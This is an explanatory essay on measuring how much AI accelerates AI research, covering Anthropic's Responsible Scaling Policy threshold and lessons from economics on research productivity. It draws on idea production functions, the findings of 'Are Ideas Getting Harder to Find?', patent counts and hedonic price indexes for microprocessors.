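# Measuring how AI speeds up AI research: lessons from the economics of research productivity

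## What an AI research acceleration metric must measure

AI companies use their own AI systems to write code, run experiments and analyse results while building the next system. If this speeds up research, better systems arrive sooner and may speed up research again. An AI research acceleration metric measures how many times faster AI improves now than it did when people did nearly all of the research themselves. Economists have studied a similar problem for decades. They compare the progress of a technology, such as computer chips or crop breeding, with the effort that went into it, and they have learned much about how this comparison goes wrong.

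The number has practical consequences, because Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has tied safety duties to it.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, which took effect on July 8, 2026, is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It pairs levels of AI capability with the safety measures that Anthropic plans to take at each. Anthropic will consider the level for automated AI research reached if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if there is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Such acceleration can happen while every researcher still has a job, so detecting it requires measurement.

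Dramatic acceleration requires that Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubling of "the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The company must compare the current rate with two baselines, both without significant AI contributions to the research: the rate it would have expected and "the fastest rate of extended progress" it has seen. Extended means over at least three generations of models, so that one unusually large advance does not determine the baseline. It must also be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", rather than to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. Finally, the automation must matter enough that even greater acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

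The wording makes the threshold harder to meet in some ways and easier in others. Doubling the pace of the fastest earlier stretch is much harder than doubling that of an average year. But "expect" allows a forecast to trigger the threshold before anyone has seen the doubling, and "plausible" requires far less than proof that AI was the cause.

Anthropic explains in a footnote that "double" means as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. Suppose that in a normal year the company trains with three times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms make each unit of computing power three times as effective. That is a ninefold scale-up. Two such years multiply to 9 × 9 = 81, so a year at double the rate means an 81-fold scale-up. Anyone who instead doubled nine to get 18 would conclude far too early that the company had crossed the threshold.

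If Anthropic crosses the threshold, it plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep central logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search those logs for problems. It also plans to test its models' behaviour systematically, try harder to break its own safeguards, and publish reports on all of this that at least one outside expert party reviews. The plans do not include halting development. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, covers an earlier version of the policy and describes the duty as a commitment to pursue the relevant goals in the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments. It recommends much more for the whole industry, including protection against theft by the most capable states, but does not promise to meet that standard alone.

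On November 2, 2026, Anthropic amended the filing for its planned sale of shares to the public to warn investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of the threshold. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the company had not judged any current model to be over the line and was still assessing the data. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), which translates the passage into Chinese, adds that the warning rests on internal estimates and on what the company expects of its next models. In the same passage, Anthropic admits that it has failed to notice large increases in its research speed in time, and that it may do so again. It missed these increases despite having full access to its own records and a policy that requires it to watch for them.

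Outsiders already disagree with its reading. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already. Cotra based this on a new estimate from METR, a nonprofit that tests and assesses AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Cotra works at METR but did not work on that assessment.

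### Task speedup, researcher uplift and acceleration

In an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, the test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the progress of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic rewrote the passage to make clear that it meant capabilities. These two quantities are very different, and both are often confused with a third, the speed of single tasks.

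Task speedup is how many times faster someone finishes a given task with AI than without it. It can be less than one. METR's trial in early 2025 found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source programmers down by 20% (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Many developers declined to take part in the follow-up because they did not want to work without AI, which is one reason Becker and colleagues distrust the newer data.

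One way to measure acceleration is to compare an older AI model with a newer one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours to speed up the same fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training). METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Running time is easy to measure, so the results can be compared without subjective judgment. But the figure covers only one task, and it excludes any speedup Opus 4.6 already provided over working without AI.

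Researcher uplift is how many times more research value a researcher produces with AI than without it, across the whole job. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, 20 of them on writing code and 20 on everything else, such as choosing what to test, interpreting results, and talking to colleagues. AI then makes the coding ten times faster but doesn't speed up the other work. The same output now takes 22 hours, 2 for coding and 20 for the rest. The uplift is 40/22, or about 1.8, and it would be only 2 even if coding took no time.

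In general, if AI speeds up a share *s* of the old working time by a factor *k*, and the researcher needs all the kinds of work in the same proportions as before, then

uplift = 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*).

With a tenfold speedup on 90% of the job, the uplift is still just 5.3.

If the researcher in the example kept coding for 20 hours a week, code output would rise tenfold, and a manager who counted lines of code would report a tenfold gain. But the hours for choosing and interpreting experiments would not change, so most of the extra code would test ideas that nobody had thought about for long. In Thomas Kwa's analysis of this limit for Anthropic's researchers, the work other than coding caps the gain however fast coding gets, if that work is a strict bottleneck. Real research is probably less rigid than the formula assumes, because people can shift towards projects that need a lot of code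 and little deliberation.

Acceleration, the quantity in Anthropic's threshold, is the current pace of progress divided by the pace in a baseline period. As long as computing power grows at its old rate, acceleration is smaller than uplift, because researchers who work faster find better algorithms sooner but do not make the company's stock of chips grow faster. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubling the pace of progress would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power still only tripled, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. In the example of the half-coding researcher, the tenfold task speedup gave an uplift of 1.8. If everyone had that uplift and algorithms improved 1.8 times as fast, overall progress would be only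 about 1.4 times as fast.

Even 1.4 is too high, because it assumes that algorithmic progress speeds up as much as the researchers do. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that progress needs both researchers to come up with ideas worth testing and computing power to find out which ones work. If ideas come 1.8 times as fast but computing power stays the same, some ideas have to wait to be tested. Using one simple production function (an equation that relates output to inputs) to account for this, Cotra estimates that researchers would need an uplift of roughly four to nine times to double the pace of progress at first, and perhaps ten times to sustain it, since the easier discoveries are made first.

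Figures that look contradictory can all be true if they measure different things. Cotra notes informal reports in which Anthropic staff put their uplift from internal models at about 12. METR's estimate of the company's acceleration was about 2, and its pilot on one task gave 1.8. Because these figures measure different things, they should not be averaged or used to refute one another. A rough check on the 12 is still possible. If the mix of work has stayed the same, an uplift of 12 means that everything AI does not speed up once took at most a twelfth of the working week, or about 3 hours and 20 minutes out of 40. That may be true in a company where AI now helps with planning and analysis as well as code, but it is a strong claim about how researchers used to spend their days, because any meetings that AI does not shorten would have to fit within those hours.

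### Output, inputs and productivity

To an economist, this is a problem of measuring productivity, which is output divided by inputs. Output is what an activity produces, and inputs are what it uses up or ties down. A bakery that makes 200 loaves with 10 hours of work has a productivity of 20 loaves an hour. If the owner buys a bigger oven and the same 10 hours now yield 300 loaves, output per hour has gone up by half, though the bakers are no better at baking. The owner must count the oven as an input too to find out whether the bakery is producing more from the same inputs. Economists use the term "total factor productivity growth" for the part of output growth that measured growth in labour and capital does not explain.

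In AI research, the output is progress, and the inputs are mainly researchers' time and experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas. Task speedup compares the hours taken to produce a fixed output. Researcher uplift is a change in output per researcher. Acceleration compares output in one period with output in another, without dividing by inputs.

Suppose a developer quadruples both its number of researchers and its experiment compute, and its models then improve twice as fast. Its acceleration is 2, but its productivity has halved, because each unit of input now produces half as much progress. The developer would pass the doubling part of Anthropic's test without any help from AI. Only the requirement that automation be a plausible cause excludes this case, and nobody can judge whether it is plausible without looking at the inputs. Applying Anthropic's short definition therefore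 requires measuring both how fast output is growing and how much of that growth the ordinary inputs would have produced anyway.

Output is hard to define because "aggregate capabilities" have no natural unit. Anthropic's definition of the threshold doesn't specify a scale, and METR relied on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9, which is far past the threshold, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. The result also depends on the baseline period. If a developer's models gained 10 points a year on some scale, then 15, and now gain 30, progress has accelerated threefold relative to the first period and twofold relative to the second.

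The metric must also account for quality. Economists who count computers have to adjust for how much more a computer does today than in 1990, or they will miss most of what the industry has achieved. Counting research results has the same problem, because a minor tweak to a training script and a new method that halves the cost of training each count as one. AI makes this worse by making the things that are easy to count, such as lines of code and finished experiments, easier to produce. Test scores avoid some of this, but Lorica points out that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. A model may improve quickly on those tasks while improving slowly on work that is harder to grade.

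Even with a good scale, somebody has to decide how much of a speedup to credit to a developer's staff, its computing power and its AI tools. These tend to grow in the same months, and they do not grow independently. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy more experiment compute for them, since otherwise their new ideas go untested. Part of the speedup then comes from compute that the company might not have bought without the AI, and the AI would have achieved less without that compute.

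## Research productivity and why it falls

To judge how much of a speedup the ordinary inputs would have produced anyway, we need to know how progress responds to research effort. Economists model this with an idea production function, an equation that relates the rate of new ideas to research effort and the stock of existing ideas. In most fields they have studied, keeping a steady pace of progress takes more and more effort. AI could therefore help a developer a great deal without speeding up its progress.

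### The idea production function

The simplest version comes from a growth model that the economist Paul Romer published in 1990. Write *A* for the level of a technology and *S* for the research effort that goes into improving it. Romer assumed that

growth rate of *A* = θ · *S*,

where θ is a constant. A fixed number of researchers then improves the technology by the same percentage every year without end, because each discovery makes later ones easier. Twice as many researchers make growth permanently twice as fast. Romer did not claim to have shown this. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the history of these models, quotes his remark that exponential growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model".

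In 1995 Charles Jones pointed out that the assumption did not fit the data. The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and nearly a million in 1987, but its economy did not grow five times as fast. Jones therefore let growth depend on how much people had already discovered. Economists now apply the resulting equation to particular technologies as well as whole economies. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to estimate it, gives it in this form:

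growth rate of *A* = θ · *S*^λ · *A*^(−β).

- *A* is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the efficiency of a training algorithm.
- *S* is research effort.
- θ (theta) sets the scale and covers everything else that makes research more or less productive.
- λ (lambda) is the response to more effort at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.75, doubling the effort multiplies growth by only 2^0.75, or about 1.7, for instance because some researchers duplicate each other's work.
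- β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, past discoveries do not slow growth, as in Romer's model. If β is 1, the same effort yields half the growth rate each time *A* doubles.

Researchers' absolute gains can still grow when β is positive. The absolute gain per year is the growth rate times *A*, so for a given effort it is proportional to *A*^(1−β). With a β of 0.2, the same team adds more transistors to a chip each year than the year before, although the percentage gain shrinks. The absolute gain shrinks only when β is above 1.

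### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020) tests Romer's assumption on individual technologies. It defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the research effort behind it. If Romer was right, this ratio stays constant. The paper looks at narrow fields because figures for a whole economy can mislead. A growing economy has more researchers but also more products to improve, so the effort per product may not have risen.

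"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by dividing research spending by the average earnings of college-educated men. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired, which the paper calls effective researchers. If a laboratory spends $10 million when a researcher costs $50,000, and later spends $40 million when one costs $100,000, its effort has doubled from 200 effective researchers to 400, though its spending has quadrupled. The method also converts spending on equipment and materials into researchers. If spending were not divided by earnings, research productivity would seem to fall even in Romer's model, because spending and wages rise along with technology.

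Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by about 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and found that research effort rose by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Chip density was still growing at about the same rate in 2014. With constant research productivity it would have been growing 18 times as fast, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

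That factor depends on whose spending is included. Other ways of adding up the industry's research give factors between 8 and 26, but Intel's spending alone gives 347. Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so its budget grew far faster than the total effort behind better chips. A productivity figure for a single AI developer could be wrong for the same reason if the developer has grown quickly and uses methods discovered elsewhere.

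Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. From 1969 to 2009, the effort to breed better corn rose 23-fold while research productivity fell by a factor of 52. For cotton, the change in research productivity depends on which research counts as an input. It fell by a factor of 3.8 if only seed research counts, but rose if research on pesticides and other crop protection also counts.

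Bloom and colleagues used a different measure of output for medicine, because life expectancy rises by a fairly steady number of years per decade rather than a steady percentage. For drugs, they counted new approvals in the United States. Research productivity fell elevenfold between 1970 and 2007, then partly recovered, and in 2014 it was a fifth of its 1970 level. For cancer, they estimated the years of life saved per published clinical trial. This figure rose until the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight years per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006. Ideas in a young field may get easier to find before they get harder, so a developer cannot assume that β has been positive throughout the short history of modern AI.

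To check whether these cases were typical, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also examines US public companies, measuring output by growth in sales, stock-market value, employment and sales per worker. All of these can change for reasons unrelated to research. Still, among the 469 firms with usable sales data over three decades, research productivity rose in only 12%, and the average decline was by a factor of 9. Across the US economy as a whole, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, halving about every 13 years.

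| Case | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 |
| Cotton, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 2.5 |
| Cotton, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | −0.9 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | not estimated |
| Heart disease, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | −7.2% | not estimated |
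| Public companies, by sales | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

Bloom and colleagues calculate β by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the growth rate of the technology. For chips, that is 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2, which means that each doubling of density lowers research productivity by 13%. This is a much smaller drop than the economy as a whole sees for the same proportional improvement. Research productivity still falls faster over time for chips, because density doubles every two years.

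AI algorithms improve even faster than chips. In Anthropic's illustration, the algorithms' efficiency triples every year. Research productivity would fall by 20% a year even with a β of 0.2, and by two-thirds with a β of 1. So a rapid decline in an AI developer's research productivity would not be a sign that the field was running out of ideas.

All these figures assume that λ is 1. Bloom and colleagues chose this value partly because economists don't agree on a better one, and partly because a lower value makes the decline smaller but doesn't remove it. With a λ of 3/4, for example, the 18-fold rise in effort on chips counts as a ninefold rise.

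### One-off and lasting gains

If a technology grows at a steady rate, the gain from increasing effort must exactly offset the loss from ideas getting harder to find. In the equation, *S*^λ has to rise as fast as *A*^β, so

λ × growth rate of *S* = β × growth rate of *A*.

Neither the amount of effort nor θ appears here. In the long run, the pace depends on how fast effort grows, whatever its starting level. This is why *Draft for comment* argues that harder ideas need not lead to stagnation, as long as effort keeps growing.

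Suppose a developer's algorithms become three times as efficient every year. For simplicity, let λ and β both be 1, so effort must also triple every year to maintain this pace. Now compare two changes. In the first, the developer suddenly doubles its effort, which then continues to triple every year. In the second, effort starts from its usual level but grows at twice the exponential rate, which means ninefold a year. The table gives the algorithms' efficiency as a multiple of the starting level.

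| | Usual growth in effort | One-off doubling of effort | Effort growing twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| After 2 years | 9 | 17 | 41 |
| After 3 years | 27 | 53 | 365 |

In the first year, both changes yield a fivefold gain, so someone with only that year's data could not tell them apart. In the third year, the developer with the one-off doubling gains 3.1-fold (53/17), barely more than usual. The developer whose effort grows twice as fast gains 8.9-fold, close to the ninefold gain needed to double the pace.

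The one-off doubling still leaves the algorithms permanently about twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been, which keeps the developer about seven and a half months ahead of its old schedule. It does not make later years more productive than they would have been without it.

How long the faster pace lasts depends on β. In the example, the pace is twice the usual just after the doubling and 1.2 times the usual a year later. With a β of 0.2, as for chips, the same drop takes five years. A developer could release several generations of models in that time, and the acceleration might look permanent.

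Past data may not be enough to predict how a sudden increase in research effort would change the pace of progress. Researchers can learn only the ratio of λ to β from a steady trend, so the record for chips fits λ = 1 and β = 0.2 as well as it fits λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1. But suddenly doubling effort would at first double the pace in the first case, and would raise the pace by only about 40% in the second. To tell these cases apart, researchers need data from periods when effort changed abruptly, or other evidence.

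The calculation can treat AI assistance as a multiplier on effort. If AI makes a developer's existing staff and computing power twice as productive and then stops improving, the developer gets a one-off gain. To keep the pace doubled in the example, effective effort must grow ninefold a year. If the effort from staff and computing power together still only triples each year, the AI multiplier must also triple every year.

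### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

The economist Brad DeLong objects in *Must-Read* (2017) that the decline comes from treating steady percentage growth as normal. Chips had become some 32 million times as dense through 25 doublings since the early 1970s, while an early draft by Bloom and colleagues put the rise in research effort at a factor of 25. DeLong is not surprised that going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density would take 25 times as many researchers as the first doubling. Measured by the density they added, researchers had become more than a million times as productive.

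Bloom and colleagues accept much of this. They call their definition of an idea convenient and say that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" For a developer, the right unit depends on what the measurement is for. Anthropic's illustration of its threshold describes progress in multiples, so the relevant quantity is the effort each further tripling takes, whether or not the ideas count as "harder" to find.

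Another criticism is that Bloom and colleagues never observe ideas directly. They observe yields, chip density or sales, and when these grow more slowly than effort would suggest, they infer that ideas have become harder to find. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) notes that this approach can match any data, since each period or industry gets its own β. Growth may have slowed for other reasons, such as regulation or weaker competition. In an example from Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, researchers develop excellent new seeds that farmers do not buy, so yields stagnate even though the research is going well.

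Fort and colleagues separately measured how many ideas research spending produces and how much growth follows from those ideas. They linked data on US firms from 1977 onwards to patents, which are an imperfect measure of ideas but a more direct one than growth. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose by about half. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10% more on research produced about 2.6% more patents. By the 2010s, it produced about 4.8% more. Patents that broke with earlier technology and influenced later inventions also became more common per research dollar, though with a boom and a slump during the period. The link between patents and growth in sales per worker did not weaken, but the growth that firms' own patents did not account for declined.

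These results are hard to reconcile with a β of 3.4 for the US economy, because a β above 1 means that the same research effort produces fewer and fewer new ideas. They are compatible with a β between 0 and 1, where a researcher finds more ideas every year, but too few to keep the stock of ideas growing by the same percentage. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that a larger flow of patents does not guarantee a faster growth rate, but they report that the stock of patents did grow faster over the period. Research spending nearly tripled, however, so research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it still fell unless the stock's growth rate also nearly tripled.

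The gap between ideas and growth is probably narrower inside an AI company than in the economy, because the company can use its own discoveries without persuading outsiders to adopt them. But a method that works in a small experiment may still fail in a large training run or clash with another improvement. If a developer's models improve more slowly than its research effort would suggest, the cause may be at any stage from the first experiment to the finished model.

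The decline may also partly reflect a fall in researchers' average ability. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the number of US researchers rose sixfold between 1960 and 2017, while their average ability fell by about 49%. They infer ability from earnings. People who left research for other work had earned less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that marginal researchers are less able than average. In their model, average ability fell mainly because far more people now go to college, so researchers come from a less selective group.

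Bloom and colleagues intended their measure of effort to allow for this, since less able researchers earn less and so add less to spending. Ekerdt and Wu reply that dividing spending by average earnings undoes the correction. If an employer with 100 researchers earning $100,000 each hires another 100 who are half as able and earn $50,000, spending rises from $10 million to $15 million. Dividing by the original wage gives 150 effective researchers, which is correct. But average pay has fallen to $75,000, and dividing by that gives 200, which is just the headcount. Effort then seems to have doubled when it rose by only half, and research productivity seems to have fallen further than it did. Bloom and colleagues knew that more college attendance could distort their wage series. They repeated their calculations with GDP per person instead of earnings and got similar results.

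If Ekerdt and Wu are right, part of the decline in research productivity will end once researchers' share of the workforce stops growing. Their correction makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high, which is equivalent to lowering β for the US economy from about 1.8 to about 1. An AI company that hires thousands of people in a few years may also lower the average ability of its researchers. Duplicated effort, the usual reason for a λ below 1, would persist even if every new researcher were as good as the last.

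The critics disagree with Bloom and colleagues about why growth has not kept up with research effort, but none disputes that it has lagged. For an AI developer, the cause matters mainly for forecasts, since falling staff quality, unlike a high β, might be temporary. Either could hold the pace of progress steady while effort grows.

### How a steady pace can hide AI's contribution

Suppose that the developer whose algorithms triple in efficiency every year, with λ and β both at 1, stops adding staff and computing power. Without AI, the algorithms would be 2.1 times as efficient after one year, 3.2 times after two and 4.3 times after three, so each year would bring a smaller percentage gain than the last. If AI triples the productivity of the same staff and computing power each year, efficiency instead rises to 3, 9 and 27 times the starting level. After three years the algorithms are more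 than six times as efficient as they would have been without AI, but the developer's acceleration is 1 because efficiency is growing at the same rate as before.

In a less extreme case, staff and computing power might together double effort every year, and AI might multiply it by another 1.5. Effort would still triple every year, and the pace would still be constant. AI would account for more than a third of the growth in effort, measured in logarithms so that the two contributions sum to the total.

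Neither developer would reach Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration, because neither has doubled its fastest earlier pace. That may be the right result if the danger comes from the speed of progress itself. But a developer with an acceleration of 1 cannot conclude from that figure that AI contributes little to its research. It first has to check whether its staff and computing power grew as fast as they did when people kept up the same pace without AI.

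## Counting discoveries and weighting them by quality

The calculations in the previous section assumed that the level of a technology was known. That works for chips, because engineers can count the transistors, but an AI developer has no such figure for its stock of research ideas. It could try to count the ideas, as Fort and colleagues did when they used patents as a proxy for inventions. Economists have studied patent counts for about a century, and most of the problems they found have a counterpart in AI companies.

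### What a patent count measures

A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for a fixed period. An examiner first checks that the invention is new and potentially useful, but the standard is not very high. *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* (Griliches 1998), a survey first published in 1990, reports that the US Patent Office approved about two-thirds of applications. The French office approved more than 90% until the mid-1970s, while the German office approved only 35%, so a patent represented different amounts of invention in different countries.

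Patents from the same office differ far more. In 1957, researchers asked the owners of a random sample of US patents how much they had gained from them. Among patents that were in use and had made money, the average gain was $577,000, but the median was only about $25,000. With unused and loss-making patents included, the average was $112,000 and the median close to zero. In Europe, owners had to keep paying renewal fees to hold on to a patent, and those who stopped revealed that they thought it was worth less than the fee. Economists used these decisions to estimate that 5 to 10% of patents accounted for half the value of all patent rights.

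One might hope that such differences average out over many patents. Griliches calculated how far they do for a single firm. Suppose that the number of patents a firm receives varies randomly from year to year (following a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events) and that the value of each patent is random too. Then the share of the variation in total value that comes from the number of patents is

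1 / (1 + *T*²),

where *T* is the standard deviation of patent values divided by their average. If all patents were equally valuable, *T* would be 0 and the count would capture everything. Estimates of *T* range from 2 to 3.6. Griliches used the upper figure, which gives 7%, and even the lower one gives only 20%. A firm's best years are mostly those in which it happened to make one very valuable invention.

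Patent counts are better for comparing firms with each other than for tracking one firm over time. Research spending statistically explains about 90% of the differences in patent numbers between firms, but only about 30% of the changes within a firm over time. An AI developer that wants to know whether its research has sped up needs to measure changes over time.

A count of discoveries that closely follows research spending may measure the input to research rather than its output. The economist Jacob Schmookler hoped in the 1950s that patents would explain the growth of US total factor productivity, but he found little correlation and eventually treated patents as a measure of inventive effort. The number of experiments an AI developer runs also mostly reflects how much went into the research, because each experiment takes staff time and computing power.

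A count of discoveries can also change when the process for reviewing and recording them changes. US patent grants peaked around 1970 and fell for most of the decade, which raised fears that inventors were running out of ideas. Griliches found that the fall was almost entirely an artefact. Applications fell very little, but the Patent Office had fewer examiners, and in 1979 it had no budget to print the patents it had approved. An AI developer could be misled in the same way if it counted improvements added to its main training recipe and a small team had to approve each one, because the count would depend on how many hours the team worked. If AI took over the reviewing, the count would jump even if nobody was finding more improvements.

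Slower changes in what companies patent are harder to spot. In the late 1980s, US residents applied for about as many patents as in the 1960s, although companies had increased their research spending by roughly 5% a year after inflation. Griliches suspected that part of the gap arose because rising wages made the time spent on an application more expensive, so companies probably stopped filing for their least valuable inventions. Data on patent renewals support this. In France, Germany and Britain, patents per scientist fell sharply between 1965 and 1975, but the estimated value of patent rights per scientist held steady in Germany and Britain and fell only slightly in France.

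When an AI agent can run a test overnight and write up the result, researchers test ideas they would once have skipped. The average experiment or paper is then worth less, so a simple count overstates how much AI has sped up research.

### Weighting patents by their influence

The most common fix is to weight each patent by how often later patents cite it. In a study of CT scanners that Griliches describes, the economist Manuel Trajtenberg estimated how much users had gained from better machines. Citation-weighted patent counts tracked these gains more closely than raw counts did, while raw counts more closely tracked what manufacturers had spent on research. *Market Value and Patent Citations* (Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg, 2001) found that citation-weighted counts also track firms' stock-market value more closely than raw counts do, mainly because investors place a high value on firms that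 hold very highly cited patents.

Citations take years to accumulate and depend on the habits of the people who cite. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020) note in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* that Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent received its first recorded citation in 1956. The Patent Office has recorded citations consistently only since 1947, so early inventions look unimportant. By contrast, a patent issued to a five-year-old in 2002 for a "method of swinging on a swing" had 11 citations by 2018, several from patents on DNA-binding proteins. Patent examiners had added many of these citations. Jaffe and de Rassenfosse warn that citation data also vary between patent offices, periods and technology fields, and that people cite strategically.

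In *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues avoid the wait by weighting each patent by how the stock market responds to news of it. This works only for companies with traded shares, and it measures what a patent is worth to its owner rather than its scientific importance. Kelly and colleagues point out that a minor scientific advance can be worth a lot if it keeps competitors out.

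Kelly and colleagues instead compared the texts of more than nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010. They looked for patents that resemble few earlier ones but many later ones. To compare two patents, they gave a word more weight if the patent used it often and few patents before the older of the two had used it. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an electric motor, for example, was among the first to contain the phrase "alternating current". Thousands of later patents used it too, so a standard method that looks at all patents at once would dismiss the phrase as commonplace. They then calculated how similar the weighted words of each pair were, on a scale from 0 to 1, and defined

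importance = total similarity to patents of the next ten years / total similarity to patents of the previous five.

Because language changes, they subtracted the average importance of all patents issued in the same year. They call the top 10% of patents by this adjusted importance breakthrough patents.

As a test, they collected about 250 historically significant patents. On average, these ranked higher than 74% of all patents on the text-based measure and 54% by citations. When they adjusted both measures for the year of issue, the gap shrank, with averages of 78% and 75%. The text-based measure is therefore most useful for comparing different periods, which a measure of progress has to do. It still put pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth. It also needs ten years of later patents, and a wave of patenting in one field, such as software, can make that field's earlier patents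 look more influential than they were. Adjusting for the year by subtracting its average also removes any improvement that all of that year's patents share equally.

An AI developer could build similar weights from its internal documents by tracking which methods later projects reuse. It might have to wait only a model generation or two to see which ones are reused, but even that is slow for a safety rule that should take effect when progress doubles. AI would also change how the documents are written. If researchers used to cite two or three related experiments and AI agents cite all of them, newer methods will seem more influential. Reports by the same AI model may share so much wording that the earliest ones look like breakthroughs.

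### Hedonic price indexes and the case of microprocessors

Another way to weight by quality is to use prices, since buyers pay more for better products. A hedonic price index uses a regression to estimate how much each characteristic contributes to a product's price, and how the price changes over time when the characteristics stay the same. Dividing sales by this index gives a measure of output in which a better product at the same price counts as more. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hedonic Models in the Producer Price Index (PPI)* (2011) counts Griliches among the method's pioneers.

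Suppose a company sells a chip with a performance score of 100 for $200 and one with a score of 150 for $300. A year later, it still sells the slower chip for $200, but it has replaced the faster one with a new model that also scores 150 and costs $200. A matched-model index, which follows the price of identical products, shows no change, because the only chip on sale in both years costs the same. A hedonic index shows that the price of a chip with a score of 150 has fallen by a third. If the new chip brings in as much revenue as the one it replaced, the company's output of fast chips has risen by half.

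Something similar happened to the official US price index for microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) reports that Intel used to cut the prices of its older chips as better ones came out. Every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 or 2001 became cheaper within a year, so a matched-model index captured the progress. Of the chips introduced between 2010 and 2012, only about 20% became cheaper that quickly. New chips kept getting better for the money, but the official index missed most of this improvement.

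Byrne and colleagues built one hedonic index from Intel's price lists and from benchmark scores that measure how fast a chip completes standard tasks. They built another from technical characteristics, such as clock speed (the number of basic steps a chip takes per second), the number of processing cores and built-in memory.

| Average yearly price change | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
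| Official matched-model index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Hedonic index, measured performance | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic index, technical characteristics | −41% | −18% | −14% |

These differences compound over time. A million dollars bought 1.3 times as much microprocessor in 2013 as in 2009 according to the official index, but almost nine times as much according to the performance-based index.

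The two hedonic indexes disagree because chip designers changed their approach. Until about 2004, they made chips faster mainly by raising clock speed. When the chips became too hot, Intel put several processing cores on each chip and improved their design. Performance kept rising by about 29% a year while clock speed barely changed. The characteristics-based regression included the number of cores, but its estimate of chip quality still moved much like clock speed.

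Some economists who rely on technical characteristics have concluded that the slowdown in price declines was real. Byrne and colleagues reply that the average list price of newly introduced chips fell by 11% a year between 2000 and 2013, even before any adjustment for quality. A rough calculation from their figures supports them. If prices fall by 11% a year while performance rises by 29%, the price per unit of performance falls by about 31%, which is closer to 42% than to 14% or 6%.

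Byrne and colleagues' preferred index depends on a judgment about which prices to trust. Intel does not publish what customers pay. It may have given large customers hidden discounts on older chips, or kept the prices of those chips high and sold few of them. Byrne and colleagues therefore used only prices from each chip's first year on the market. When they included all list prices, the index fell 27% a year from 2009 to 2013.

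The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since adopted a hedonic model for desktop microprocessors that includes a performance benchmark. But few chips are on sale at any time, and such small samples limit what a regression can do. *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) found that simpler models produce steadier results with so little data, though possibly with more bias.

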